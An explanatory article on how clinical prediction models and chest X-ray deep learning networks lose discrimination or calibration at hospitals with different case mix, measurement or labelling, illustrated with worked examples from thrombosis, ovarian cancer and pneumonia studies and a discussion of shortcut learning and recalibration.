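# Why diagnostic and risk models lose accuracy at hospitals with different patients, and how they are updated

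## What case mix does to a model's predictions

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now or will have some outcome later. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to test, treat, refer or watch more closely. A diagnostic model might estimate the chance that a patient with a swollen leg has a blood clot, while a prognostic model might estimate the chance of a heart attack within ten years. Some models are regression equations with eight or ten terms and others are neural networks that analyze a whole X-ray image, but almost all of them output a single number between 0 and 1.

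Researchers fit a model to patients at some hospitals, and other hospitals then use it on their own patients. The new patients usually have a different case mix, meaning that their characteristics, the severity of their illness and the share who have the disease differ. The model may then rank patients less well, give probabilities that are too high or too low, or both. A change of patients alone can change one measure of accuracy and leave another unchanged, so a loss of accuracy is often not due to bad model building.

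### From a patient to a probability

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) give a complete model small enough to calculate by hand. It estimates the probability of deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a leg vein that can travel to the lungs. They fitted it to 1,295 primary care patients, 22% of whom had a clot.

The calculation starts from a constant of −5.02. It adds 0.71 if the patient is male, 0.76 for use of oral contraceptives, 0.50 for cancer, 0.42 for recent surgery, 0.67 if the leg has had no injury, 0.53 for distended veins, 1.15 if the calves differ by at least 3 cm, and 2.43 for an abnormal D-dimer, a blood test for the breakdown products of clots. The sum is the linear predictor. It lies on the log-odds scale, where odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having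 it (20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25). The last step turns it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−linear predictor))

For a man with no leg injury, a swollen calf and an abnormal D-dimer, the model's terms add up to −0.06, which corresponds to a 49% probability of a clot. With a normal D-dimer, the sum would be −2.49 and the probability 8%. The constant depends on how common clots were among the 1,295 patients used to fit the model, and the coefficients depend on how strongly each finding was associated with a clot in those patients. The right constant and coefficients may be different at another clinic.

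### Ranking, probabilities and decisions

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or C-statistic, which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no patient would then look ill enough to treat.

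Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, one in five of them should have the outcome. The crudest check divides the number of observed cases by the number expected, which is the sum of the predicted probabilities. The calibration intercept is the constant that must be added to every patient's predicted log-odds to make the expected total equal the observed total, so a positive value means that the predictions are too low. The calibration slope is the factor by which the log-odds must be multiplied to fit the new site. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A calibration plot sets predicted against observed rates across the whole range and can reveal errors that cancel out in the summary figures.

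Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had cancer. The AUC was very good, at 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The calibration intercept was 0.81 and the slope 0.93, so the predicted probabilities were too low at almost every level of risk, but their spread was about right.

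Whether such errors matter depends on the decision, which net benefit takes into account. To calculate it at a chosen risk threshold, false positives are weighted by the harm of unneeded treatment and subtracted from true positives, and the result is divided by the number of patients. A surgeon who operates extensively whenever the probability of cancer is 10% or more accepts up to nine unneeded operations for each cancer treated, so each false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. Of 894 women, ADNEX flagged 414 with cancer and 164 without at that threshold. Its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for extensive surgery on every woman and 0 for extensive surgery on none. Because nearly half the women had cancer, the model was only slightly better at this threshold than operating extensively on all of them, despite its AUC of 0.91.

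In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every validation report the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of the predicted probabilities in patients with and without the outcome. Many studies don't do this. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) cites a review of models for colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver, in which nearly all the models had a reported measure of discrimination but fewer than half had any assessment of calibration.

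### Three kinds of shift and two worked examples

In a covariate shift, the distribution of patient characteristics differs between hospitals, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk of the disease or outcome. This happens, for example, when a model fitted to younger patients is used on older ones and a 70-year-old has the same risk at both hospitals. In a prevalence shift, the share of patients with the disease differs between hospitals, but the distribution of characteristics among diseased patients is the same at both, as is the distribution among healthy patients.

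An association shift is a change in how strongly a predictor is related to the outcome. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from dementia research. Body mass index and cholesterol relate to dementia differently at different ages, and two models developed in a younger group underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones in an older group. Refitting the intercept did not correct this, because the error was in the coefficients.

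Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use the wider term "concept shift" for any change in the risk of a patient with given characteristics. They warn that pure shifts are rare in medicine and that several usually happen together. Studying the pure cases is still useful because it separates effects that are mixed together in real data.

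When disease prevalence differs between hospitals, the same test result correctly implies different probabilities of disease. Suppose a blood marker follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 in healthy patients and mean 1 in diseased ones. A value of 1.5 is then about 2.72 times as likely in a diseased patient as in a healthy one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after the test are the odds before it times 2.72. At a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.68, a probability of 40%. Where 50% have it, they rise from 1 to 2.72, a probability of 73%.

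The AUC is 0.76 at both hospitals. For two normal distributions, it depends only on the distance between the means and on the two variances, not on the disease rate. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2018) use the formula for this in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on performance of prediction models*.

If the 50% hospital uses the model from the 20% hospital unchanged, the linear predictor is the marker value minus 1.89 when it should be the marker value minus 0.50. The calibration slope is still exactly 1, but the constant is 1.39 too low, so the average prediction is about 25% although half the patients are ill. If doctors treat at a predicted risk of 30% or above, the model's net benefit is 0.21, compared with 0.29 for treating everybody and 0.32 for the same model with the right constant. A model can therefore keep exactly the same AUC and still do more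 harm than having no model. Only the constant needs correcting here, and the odds correction used for antibiotic resistance can calculate it from the local disease rate alone.

A covariate shift can lower a model's AUC even when the model stays perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk correctly at two hospitals. At the first, half the patients have a 10% risk of falling ill and half have a 50% risk, so 30% fall ill overall. The high-risk half accounts for five sixths of those who fall ill and 36% of those who stay well, which gives an AUC of about 0.74, counting ties as half. At the second hospital, half the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk, so 30% again fall ill. The higher-risk half accounts for only two thirds of those who fall ill and 43% of those who stay well, and the AUC is about 0.62.

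The model is still correct at the second hospital, but the patients there are more alike and therefore harder to tell apart. This difference can be seen before any outcomes are observed, because the standard deviation of the linear predictor is 1.10 at the first hospital and 0.49 at the second. Debray and colleagues therefore ask researchers who publish a model to report the mean and standard deviation of its linear predictor, so that later users can compare their own patients. An AUC at a new site reflects both the case mix and the validity of the model there. *Model-Based ROC Curve* addresses this problem, and the model-based C-statistic used for the cardiovascular models is one way to separate the two.

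### When the measurement differs

A hospital may also measure the same patients differently, which none of the three shifts covers. Butler and colleagues describe a plausible hypothetical case in which a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the input data have a different distribution there, so they treat the problem as a covariate shift and use importance weighting, which refits the model with more weight on the original patients who resemble the new hospital's. This does not help, because the two hospitals use different monitors that give different readings for the same patient. The solution is to convert one monitor's readings to the other's scale.

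Luijken and colleagues divide measurement differences into random, systematic and differential error. The marker from the first worked example illustrates the first two. If the second hospital's assay is less precise and adds random noise with a variance of 1, the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.69. The correct coefficient for the marker halves, so the original model has a calibration slope of 0.5 there. Anyone looking only at the data would report an association shift, although the disease and the patients are the same. If the assay is precise but reads 0.5 too high for everybody, the AUC stays at 0.76 and every linear predictor is 0.5 too high, which looks like a change in prevalence. Differential error means that staff measure diseased and healthy patients differently, for example because they take a fuller history from someone they already suspect is ill. It can raise or lower the AUC.

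Family history of prostate cancer, for example, is recorded differently in research and in clinical practice. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, researchers following a protocol record every affected relative, including a distant one who had a harmless tumour at an advanced age. Clinicians tend to record only striking cases, such as a close relative who had an aggressive cancer when young. A recorded family history therefore goes with a higher risk in clinical records than in trial data, so its coefficient is larger in a model fitted to clinical records.

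Outcome definitions also change. The move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 criteria shifted the emphasis from signs of inflammation to failing organs, so a different set of patients counted as cases. A hospital's recorded disease rate can therefore jump even if its patients have not changed.

### Causes, effects and what stays stable

In the marker example, calibration got worse and discrimination was preserved, while the reverse happened in the example with two risk groups. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proposes that which result to expect depends on whether the model predicts effects from causes or causes from effects.

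Prognostic models mostly predict effects from causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. Diagnostic models mostly predict causes from effects, such as a heart attack from the chest pain and abnormal electrocardiogram it produced. Van Amsterdam defines a shift in case mix as a change in the distribution of the cause, with the mechanism from cause to effect unchanged. This is a covariate shift for a prognostic model and a prevalence shift for a diagnostic one. A model that predicts effects from causes therefore keeps its calibration while its discrimination changes, and a model that predicts causes from effects keeps its discrimination while its calibration changes.

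Sensitivity, the share of diseased patients above a threshold, depends only on diseased patients, and specificity, the share of healthy patients at or below it, depends only on healthy patients. If the distribution of X within each group stays the same, so do both figures at every threshold, and so does the AUC, however many patients each group contains. Calibration depends on the gap between the predicted and the true risk at each value of X. For a perfectly calibrated model, this gap is zero at every value found among its original patients. If a new hospital has more patients at some of these values and fewer at others, the average gap is still zero, because only the weights on the same zero gaps have changed.

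The argument about calibration holds only if the new patients lie within the range of the original patients and the model was perfectly calibrated for them. A model whose predictions were slightly off for patients over eighty will be less accurate on average at a hospital with many more patients of that age, even though no individual risk has changed.

To test the rule, van Amsterdam reused a systematic review of cardiovascular models, with 1,170 validations of 342 models that had an AUC both from the original study and from elsewhere. The test compared relative changes in the part of the AUC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.76 to 0.63 counts as a loss of half. If the rule holds, this change should vary less among diagnostic models than among prognostic ones, and it did. The variance was 0.019 for diagnostic models, about 0.12 times that for prognostic models. The corresponding standard deviations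 were roughly 14% and 40%. The revised version of April 2025 reports the inverse ratio, prognostic to diagnostic, as 8.2 (95% confidence interval 3.41 to 15.10).

The evidence is weakest for diagnostic models, with only 16 validations of 11 models. Validations of the same model are also not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the interval suggests. The review had no figures on calibration, which leaves half of the rule untested. The direction of the results agrees with the theory, but 11 models are too few to support a much stronger conclusion.

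A change in case mix can alter both calibration and sensitivity when the predictor and outcome share a cause. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. Suppose 80% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have yellow fingers, and 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, whatever the colour of their fingers. If the share of smokers rises from 20% to 50%, the risk rises from 8.2% to 9.5% for people with yellow fingers and from 1.5% to 2.6% for those without, so the model is no longer calibrated. Sensitivity also changes, because the share of cancer patients with yellow fingers rises from 59% to 73%. Both measures can also change when the predictor or outcome causes the other and the hospital acts directly on the effect, for example by using a different scanner or a treatment that prevents the outcome.

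Many real models also combine causes and effects of the condition they predict. In the thrombosis model, cancer, surgery and contraceptives help to cause clots, while a swollen calf and an abnormal D-dimer result from them. Debray and colleagues tested this model on three further groups of patients.

| Patients | Number | With a clot | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
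| Original, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| Group A, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Group B, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Group C, secondary care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

Group A roughly follows the rule for diagnosis. If only the disease rate had changed, the intercept would be about −0.4 and the AUC would be unchanged, and the observed figures are within sampling error of both. Group B does not follow the rule, because a pure prevalence shift would have produced an intercept of about −0.6, yet the model was almost right on average and its AUC rose. Only 46% of these patients had an abnormal D-dimer, against 69% originally, and the nine-point fall in the clot rate could by itself explain at most nine points of that 23-point drop. Doctors were evidently investigating a broader range of people, whose test results lowered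 the model's predictions accordingly, as one would expect in a covariate shift. In Group C the disease rate hardly differed from the original, but a patient with given findings had nearly twice the odds of a clot that the model predicted. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacked important predictors. Knowing that a model is diagnostic is therefore a poor guide to which measure will hold, because that depends on what changed.

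Missing predictors are also the main objection to the part of the rule under which prognostic models stay calibrated. In *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025) build a minimal model of an outcome with several causes. Consider APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In the model, people develop the disease if they have certain causes that every case requires and also either carry the variant or have an alternative cause, such as smoking. Suppose 25% of a population carry the variant, 30% have the required causes and 15% have an alternative cause. Carriers then have a 30% risk, and 10.9% of the whole population develop the disease. In a second population, the three figures are 30%, 40% and 20%, so the carriers' true risk is 40% and the overall rate is 17.6%.

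In the second population, the original prediction of 30% is too low for carriers, and adjusting it to the new disease rate while assuming constant sensitivity and specificity gives 43%, which is too high. The carriers' prediction holds only if the required causes are equally common in both places, and nobody has measured those causes. Sadatsafavi and colleagues offer a compromise for when only the disease rate is known. Their method raises the odds of all three groups of causes by the same ratio until the total matches that rate, which gives 38% here.

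In their simulations, no method was best in every case. When the causes tended to rise and fall together, adjusting for the disease rate usually lost less information than leaving the predictions alone, and the compromise lost least. These results are theoretical and cover only a single yes-or-no marker, but the same difficulty arises for risk scores with many variables. Van Amsterdam's proof remains valid because it assumes that patients with given characteristics have a stable risk, but the difficulty makes that assumption hard to believe. Van Amsterdam concedes that calibration may fail when variables outside the model shift too.

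Systematic reviews find that sensitivity and specificity vary with the disease rate, which is known as the spectrum effect. One reason is that "diseased" covers both mild and severe cases, and a specialist hospital that sees more patients with the disease often sees sicker ones as well.

### Why one validation does not settle the matter

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) conclude in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no study can certify a model for all sites, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. One of their examples is a model for death in hospital from COVID-19, which researchers tested in 24 patient groups from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77, but the range to expect in a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The range for the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital adopting the model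 could find that it predicted more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or little more than half as many.

A model can also become less accurate over time at the same hospitals. In a study of operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, initially predicted 5.6% mortality on average, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Surgeons were operating on older patients, which raised the predictions, while better care reduced deaths. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual mortality.

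Van Calster and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to validate a model locally before using it, then to monitor and update it. Swaminathan and colleagues doubt that this is practical. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and validating a sepsis model separately at each one would cost too much and often involve too few patients to be conclusive. They would rather have investigators find out why a model is miscalibrated, because the explanation can also be applied at hospitals that have no data of their own. One such explanation might be that trial protocols record family history differently from clinics.

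A local check finds errors in a model's predictions, but a hospital needs to know the cause to decide whether to correct them. Both steps take data and expertise that a small hospital may lack, but correcting a model without knowing why it fails is risky. Swaminathan and colleagues imagine a model for cancer recurrence that fails at Hospital B because pathologists there examine tumours differently from those at Hospital A, where the model was built. Recalibrating the model on Hospital B's patients would correct its predictions. But if Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, it should keep the original model.

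## Pneumonia detection on chest X-rays in three US hospital systems

The thrombosis model has eight predictors, and a new clinic can check whether it measures each one the same way. A neural network that analyzes X-rays has no such list, because it computes a probability from tens of thousands of pixels. It can use anything in the image that separates ill from healthy patients in the training data, even if it has nothing to do with the lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, examined how such a network performs when it moves between hospitals.

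### The hospitals and the network

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia was about 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai X-rays as in the others.

| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
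| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| X-rays labelled as pneumonia | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

The labels come from radiologists' written reports. In Indiana, curators read the reports. At NIH, software searched them using handwritten rules. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues labelled 405 reports by hand and used them to train a text model, which labelled the rest.

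The network was DenseNet-121, a convolutional neural network with almost seven million adjustable weights. A network of this type detects small patterns such as edges and combines them into larger shapes. DenseNet-121 started with weights learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Zech and colleagues then trained it to detect pneumonia and eight other findings on X-rays reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. They used 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for training, 10% to decide when to stop training and 20% for testing. They tested the pneumonia networks on the Indiana X-rays but did not train them on those X-rays.

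### Results at home and elsewhere

Zech and colleagues trained one network on X-rays from NIH, one on X-rays from Mount Sinai and one on both sets. This allowed five comparisons between a network's performance on X-rays from where it was trained and its performance on X-rays from another hospital system.

| Training hospital | AUC at home (95% interval) | Tested at | AUC there (95% interval) | P value |
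|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Mount Sinai | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | below 0.001 |
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | Indiana | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) | 0.58 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | NIH | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | below 0.001 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | Indiana | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | Indiana | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) | 0.001 |

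The AUC was lower at outside hospitals in all five comparisons, and three of the differences were statistically significant. The other two involved Indiana, which had 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop in AUC.

Part of each fall may come from the different case mix alone. Comparing two networks on the same X-rays removes this effect. On the Mount Sinai test X-rays, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 and the NIH network 0.695, a difference of 0.107. On the NIH test X-rays, the NIH network scored 0.750 and the Mount Sinai network 0.717, a difference of only 0.033. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai, but even the NIH network's score at NIH was 0.052 below the Mount Sinai network's score at Mount Sinai. NIH patients with and without pneumonia may have been harder to tell apart, or their labels may have been less accurate. NIH also had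 less than a tenth as many pneumonia cases for training.

Zech and colleagues also simulated a screening programme that has to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At that sensitivity, the network trained at Mount Sinai correctly ruled out pneumonia in 43% of patients without the disease at Mount Sinai, 17.5% at NIH and 9% in Indiana. They chose a new threshold at each site, so the losses come from the network ranking patients less accurately, not from using a threshold set for another hospital.

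### How pooling produced an AUC of 0.931

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test X-rays. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on those from NIH. The combined AUC is higher than either because it includes comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

Each pair used to calculate the AUC has one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. The published results imply that about 92% of the combined test X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of those without it came from NIH. About 74% of pairs (0.92 × 0.80) therefore consist of a Mount Sinai X-ray with pneumonia and an NIH X-ray without it. The other shares are calculated the same way.

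| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly by hospital alone | Ranked correctly by the pooled network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 74% | 100% | at least 98% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18% | 50% (ties) | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6% | 50% (ties) | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 2% | 0% | unknown |
| All pairs | | 100% | 86% | 93% |

Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives the right order for the 74% of pairs in the first row and a tie for the 24% in which both patients come from the same hospital. Counting ties as half gives 0.74 + 0.12, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues calculated this from the actual data and got 0.861, which is higher than either single-hospital network scored on X-rays from its own hospital.

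Pairs from a single hospital contribute about 0.19 to the pooled network's AUC (0.18 × 0.805 + 0.06 × 0.733). For the AUC to reach 0.931, pairs from different hospitals must contribute another 0.74, which is possible only if the network ranks at least 98% of the pairs in the first row correctly. It could have ranked some of these correctly without recognizing the hospital. The network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the same combined X-rays, so by the same arithmetic it ranked about 90% of the first-row pairs correctly without any training on NIH images. Mount Sinai's pneumonia patients may have looked sicker than NIH's patients without pneumonia.

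A doctor at Mount Sinai compares Mount Sinai patients with one another, so the relevant AUC there is the pooled network's 0.805, almost the same as the 0.802 of the network trained at Mount Sinai alone. The pooled network's AUC in Indiana was 0.815, no worse than its results within each hospital. This was also higher than either single-hospital network achieved in Indiana, although the intervals overlap. The pooled network's AUC appears to fall from 0.931 to 0.815 mainly because the combined test overstated how well it detected pneumonia.

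### Recognizing the hospital and the scanner

A network can rank patients by hospital only if the image reveals the hospital. To check whether it does, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where an X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

When Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right were especially informative. Differences in image processing or compression may account for much of the evidence elsewhere in the image.

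Departments within one hospital were just as easy to distinguish. A network correctly identified the department for all 5,805 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and all 449 from its emergency department. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a network trained for a single hospital could use the type of scanner to help predict the disease.

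In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. Some shortcuts produce good scores at every hospital without helping doctors diagnose new patients. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so a network can score well by detecting drains. It may then miss patients who have just arrived in an emergency department and have no drain yet.

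### An experiment that varied only prevalence

A network may be able to recognize the hospital without using that information to detect pneumonia. To test whether a pneumonia detector uses it, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. Exactly 5% of every group had pneumonia, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. The AUC for ranking patients by hospital alone can be calculated from that division.

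| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC on both training hospitals | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did as well in Indiana as it did on them. The AUC on the training hospitals rose as the difference in prevalence between them grew, regardless of which had more pneumonia. Because the hospitals, scanners and labelling methods were the same in all five groups, this is the best evidence in the study that the networks used the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia.

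The evidence that imbalance makes a network less accurate at other hospitals is weaker. The AUC in Indiana was lower for all four unbalanced groups than for the balanced group, but the 95% intervals overlapped between the balanced group (0.645 to 0.819) and the group most skewed towards Mount Sinai (0.552 to 0.730). Only 10 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases in the skewed group came from NIH, so the network also had less varied cases to learn from.

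### What recalibration could repair

The predicted probabilities transferred even less well than the ranking. Zech and colleagues report calibration slopes from 0.047, for the network trained at Mount Sinai and tested at NIH, to 10.4, for the network trained at NIH and tested at Mount Sinai. Slopes this extreme probably relate observed rates directly to predicted probabilities, whereas calibration slopes usually use log-odds. If so, when the Mount Sinai network's predicted probability rose by 10 percentage points, the observed pneumonia rate at NIH rose by about half a point.

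Prevalence explains much of this. The odds of pneumonia were 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. If nothing else differed, an odds correction would divide the predicted odds by about 43, turning a prediction of 50% into 2.3%. Logistic recalibration on NIH patients could also correct the spread of the predictions. Zech and colleagues tried neither method, but both are simple once a hospital has the necessary local data.

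Neither method would raise the Mount Sinai network's AUC of 0.717 at NIH, because both apply the same increasing function to every patient's score and so leave the patients' ranking unchanged. Suppose a network adds 2 to the log-odds whenever an image comes from a portable scanner. A patient with pneumonia imaged on a fixed scanner scores 1 because of signs in the lungs, while a patient without pneumonia imaged on a portable scanner scores 2 because of the scanner alone. The patient without pneumonia ranks higher, and adding the same constant to both scores or multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't change that. Correcting the ranking requires refitting the network on local data so that the scanner counts for less.

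A cue that is the same in every image at the new hospital does less harm, because it shifts all the scores by about the same amount and intercept recalibration can remove that shift. The network ranks patients less accurately when cues vary within the hospital, as scanners do, or when it learned to give too little weight to the lungs because the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia so well in the training data.

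### Differences in patients and labels

If prevalence alone had differed, each network's AUC would have stayed the same. AUCs fell between NIH and Mount Sinai, so something else differed too, but shortcuts are only one possible explanation.

Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. The label "pneumonia" was also broader at Mount Sinai, where the text model counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Part of the difference between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore reflect how the labels were made. When an NIH network is applied at Mount Sinai, the patients are sicker, the outcome is defined differently and the scanners are unfamiliar. Zech and colleagues had too little information about the patients to separate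 these effects. The experiment on prevalence is more convincing than the five comparisons because it holds these differences constant.

### COVID-19 detectors built from separate collections

In 2020, several groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Ranking these X-rays by source alone gives an AUC of 1, compared with 0.861 in the pneumonia data. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) examined what such networks had learned.

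DeGrave and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 on 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and on negative X-rays from the NIH. The network did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays did similarly badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region. Simpler models had the same problem. It also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" did not explain it.

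They then altered the images directly. When they swapped the left-right markers of one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds.

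An external test can miss a shortcut that exists at both the training hospital and the test hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, it raises the AUC at both, so a high AUC at the test hospital does not prove that a network detects the disease.

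More careful data collection can remove some shortcuts, but it does not guarantee accuracy at other hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. In *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, the developers of a network for COVID-19 and other viral pneumonias took precautions against biased data. The network was still useful at an independent hospital, but less accurate.

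### Whether newer networks still encode the hospital

Neural networks can still identify the source of a chest X-ray with high accuracy. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained one on public collections from NIH, Stanford, a Boston hospital and a Spanish hospital. It correctly identified the source of at least 99.9% of the X-rays from three of the collections and 90% of those from Stanford. All the images showed the same view of the chest, so the network could not have relied on differences in view.

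Many recent networks first learn from large numbers of X-rays without diagnoses, but the features they learn still differ by hospital. Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026), in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, pretrained a network this way on NIH and Stanford images. A simple linear classifier could then identify an image's hospital from the network's internal features with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adversarial training to align the features reduced this to 85.0%, but the average AUC for pneumonia on a third collection also fell, from 0.780 to 0.724, and results varied much more between runs. The third collection consists of NIH X-rays relabeled by radiologists, so it did not test the network at a new hospital.

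In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) found that networks trained to match X-rays with written reports also pick up information about the X-rays' source. This result is less certain because they had no verified hospital labels and inferred the source from how the files were organized.

A network may encode the hospital or the treatment without relying on it for a diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such reliance in MedCLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on its features. For pneumothorax at NIH, the AUC was 0.840 for patients with a chest drain and 0.812 for those without. They cite a much larger gap for an earlier DenseNet-121, 0.940 against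 0.770. MedCLIP may depend less on drains, but label errors could also hide a larger gap. Of five images they inspected, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none. The classifiers' probabilities were poorly calibrated, and mostly overconfident, despite AUCs between 0.839 and 0.905.

### Recent tests of accuracy at other hospitals

Recent studies disagree about how much accuracy networks lose at other hospitals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on NIH X-rays. They tested both networks on X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 on NIH X-rays to 0.824 on Stanford's over the eight findings labelled in both sets, but rose from 0.829 on NIH X-rays to 0.893 on Hanoi's over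 ten findings. The transformer's results followed the same pattern. Panels of radiologists had labelled the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays, while software had labelled the NIH ones, and cleaner labels can raise an AUC even if the network is no better. Zech and colleagues had warned that external results could exceed internal ones for this reason.

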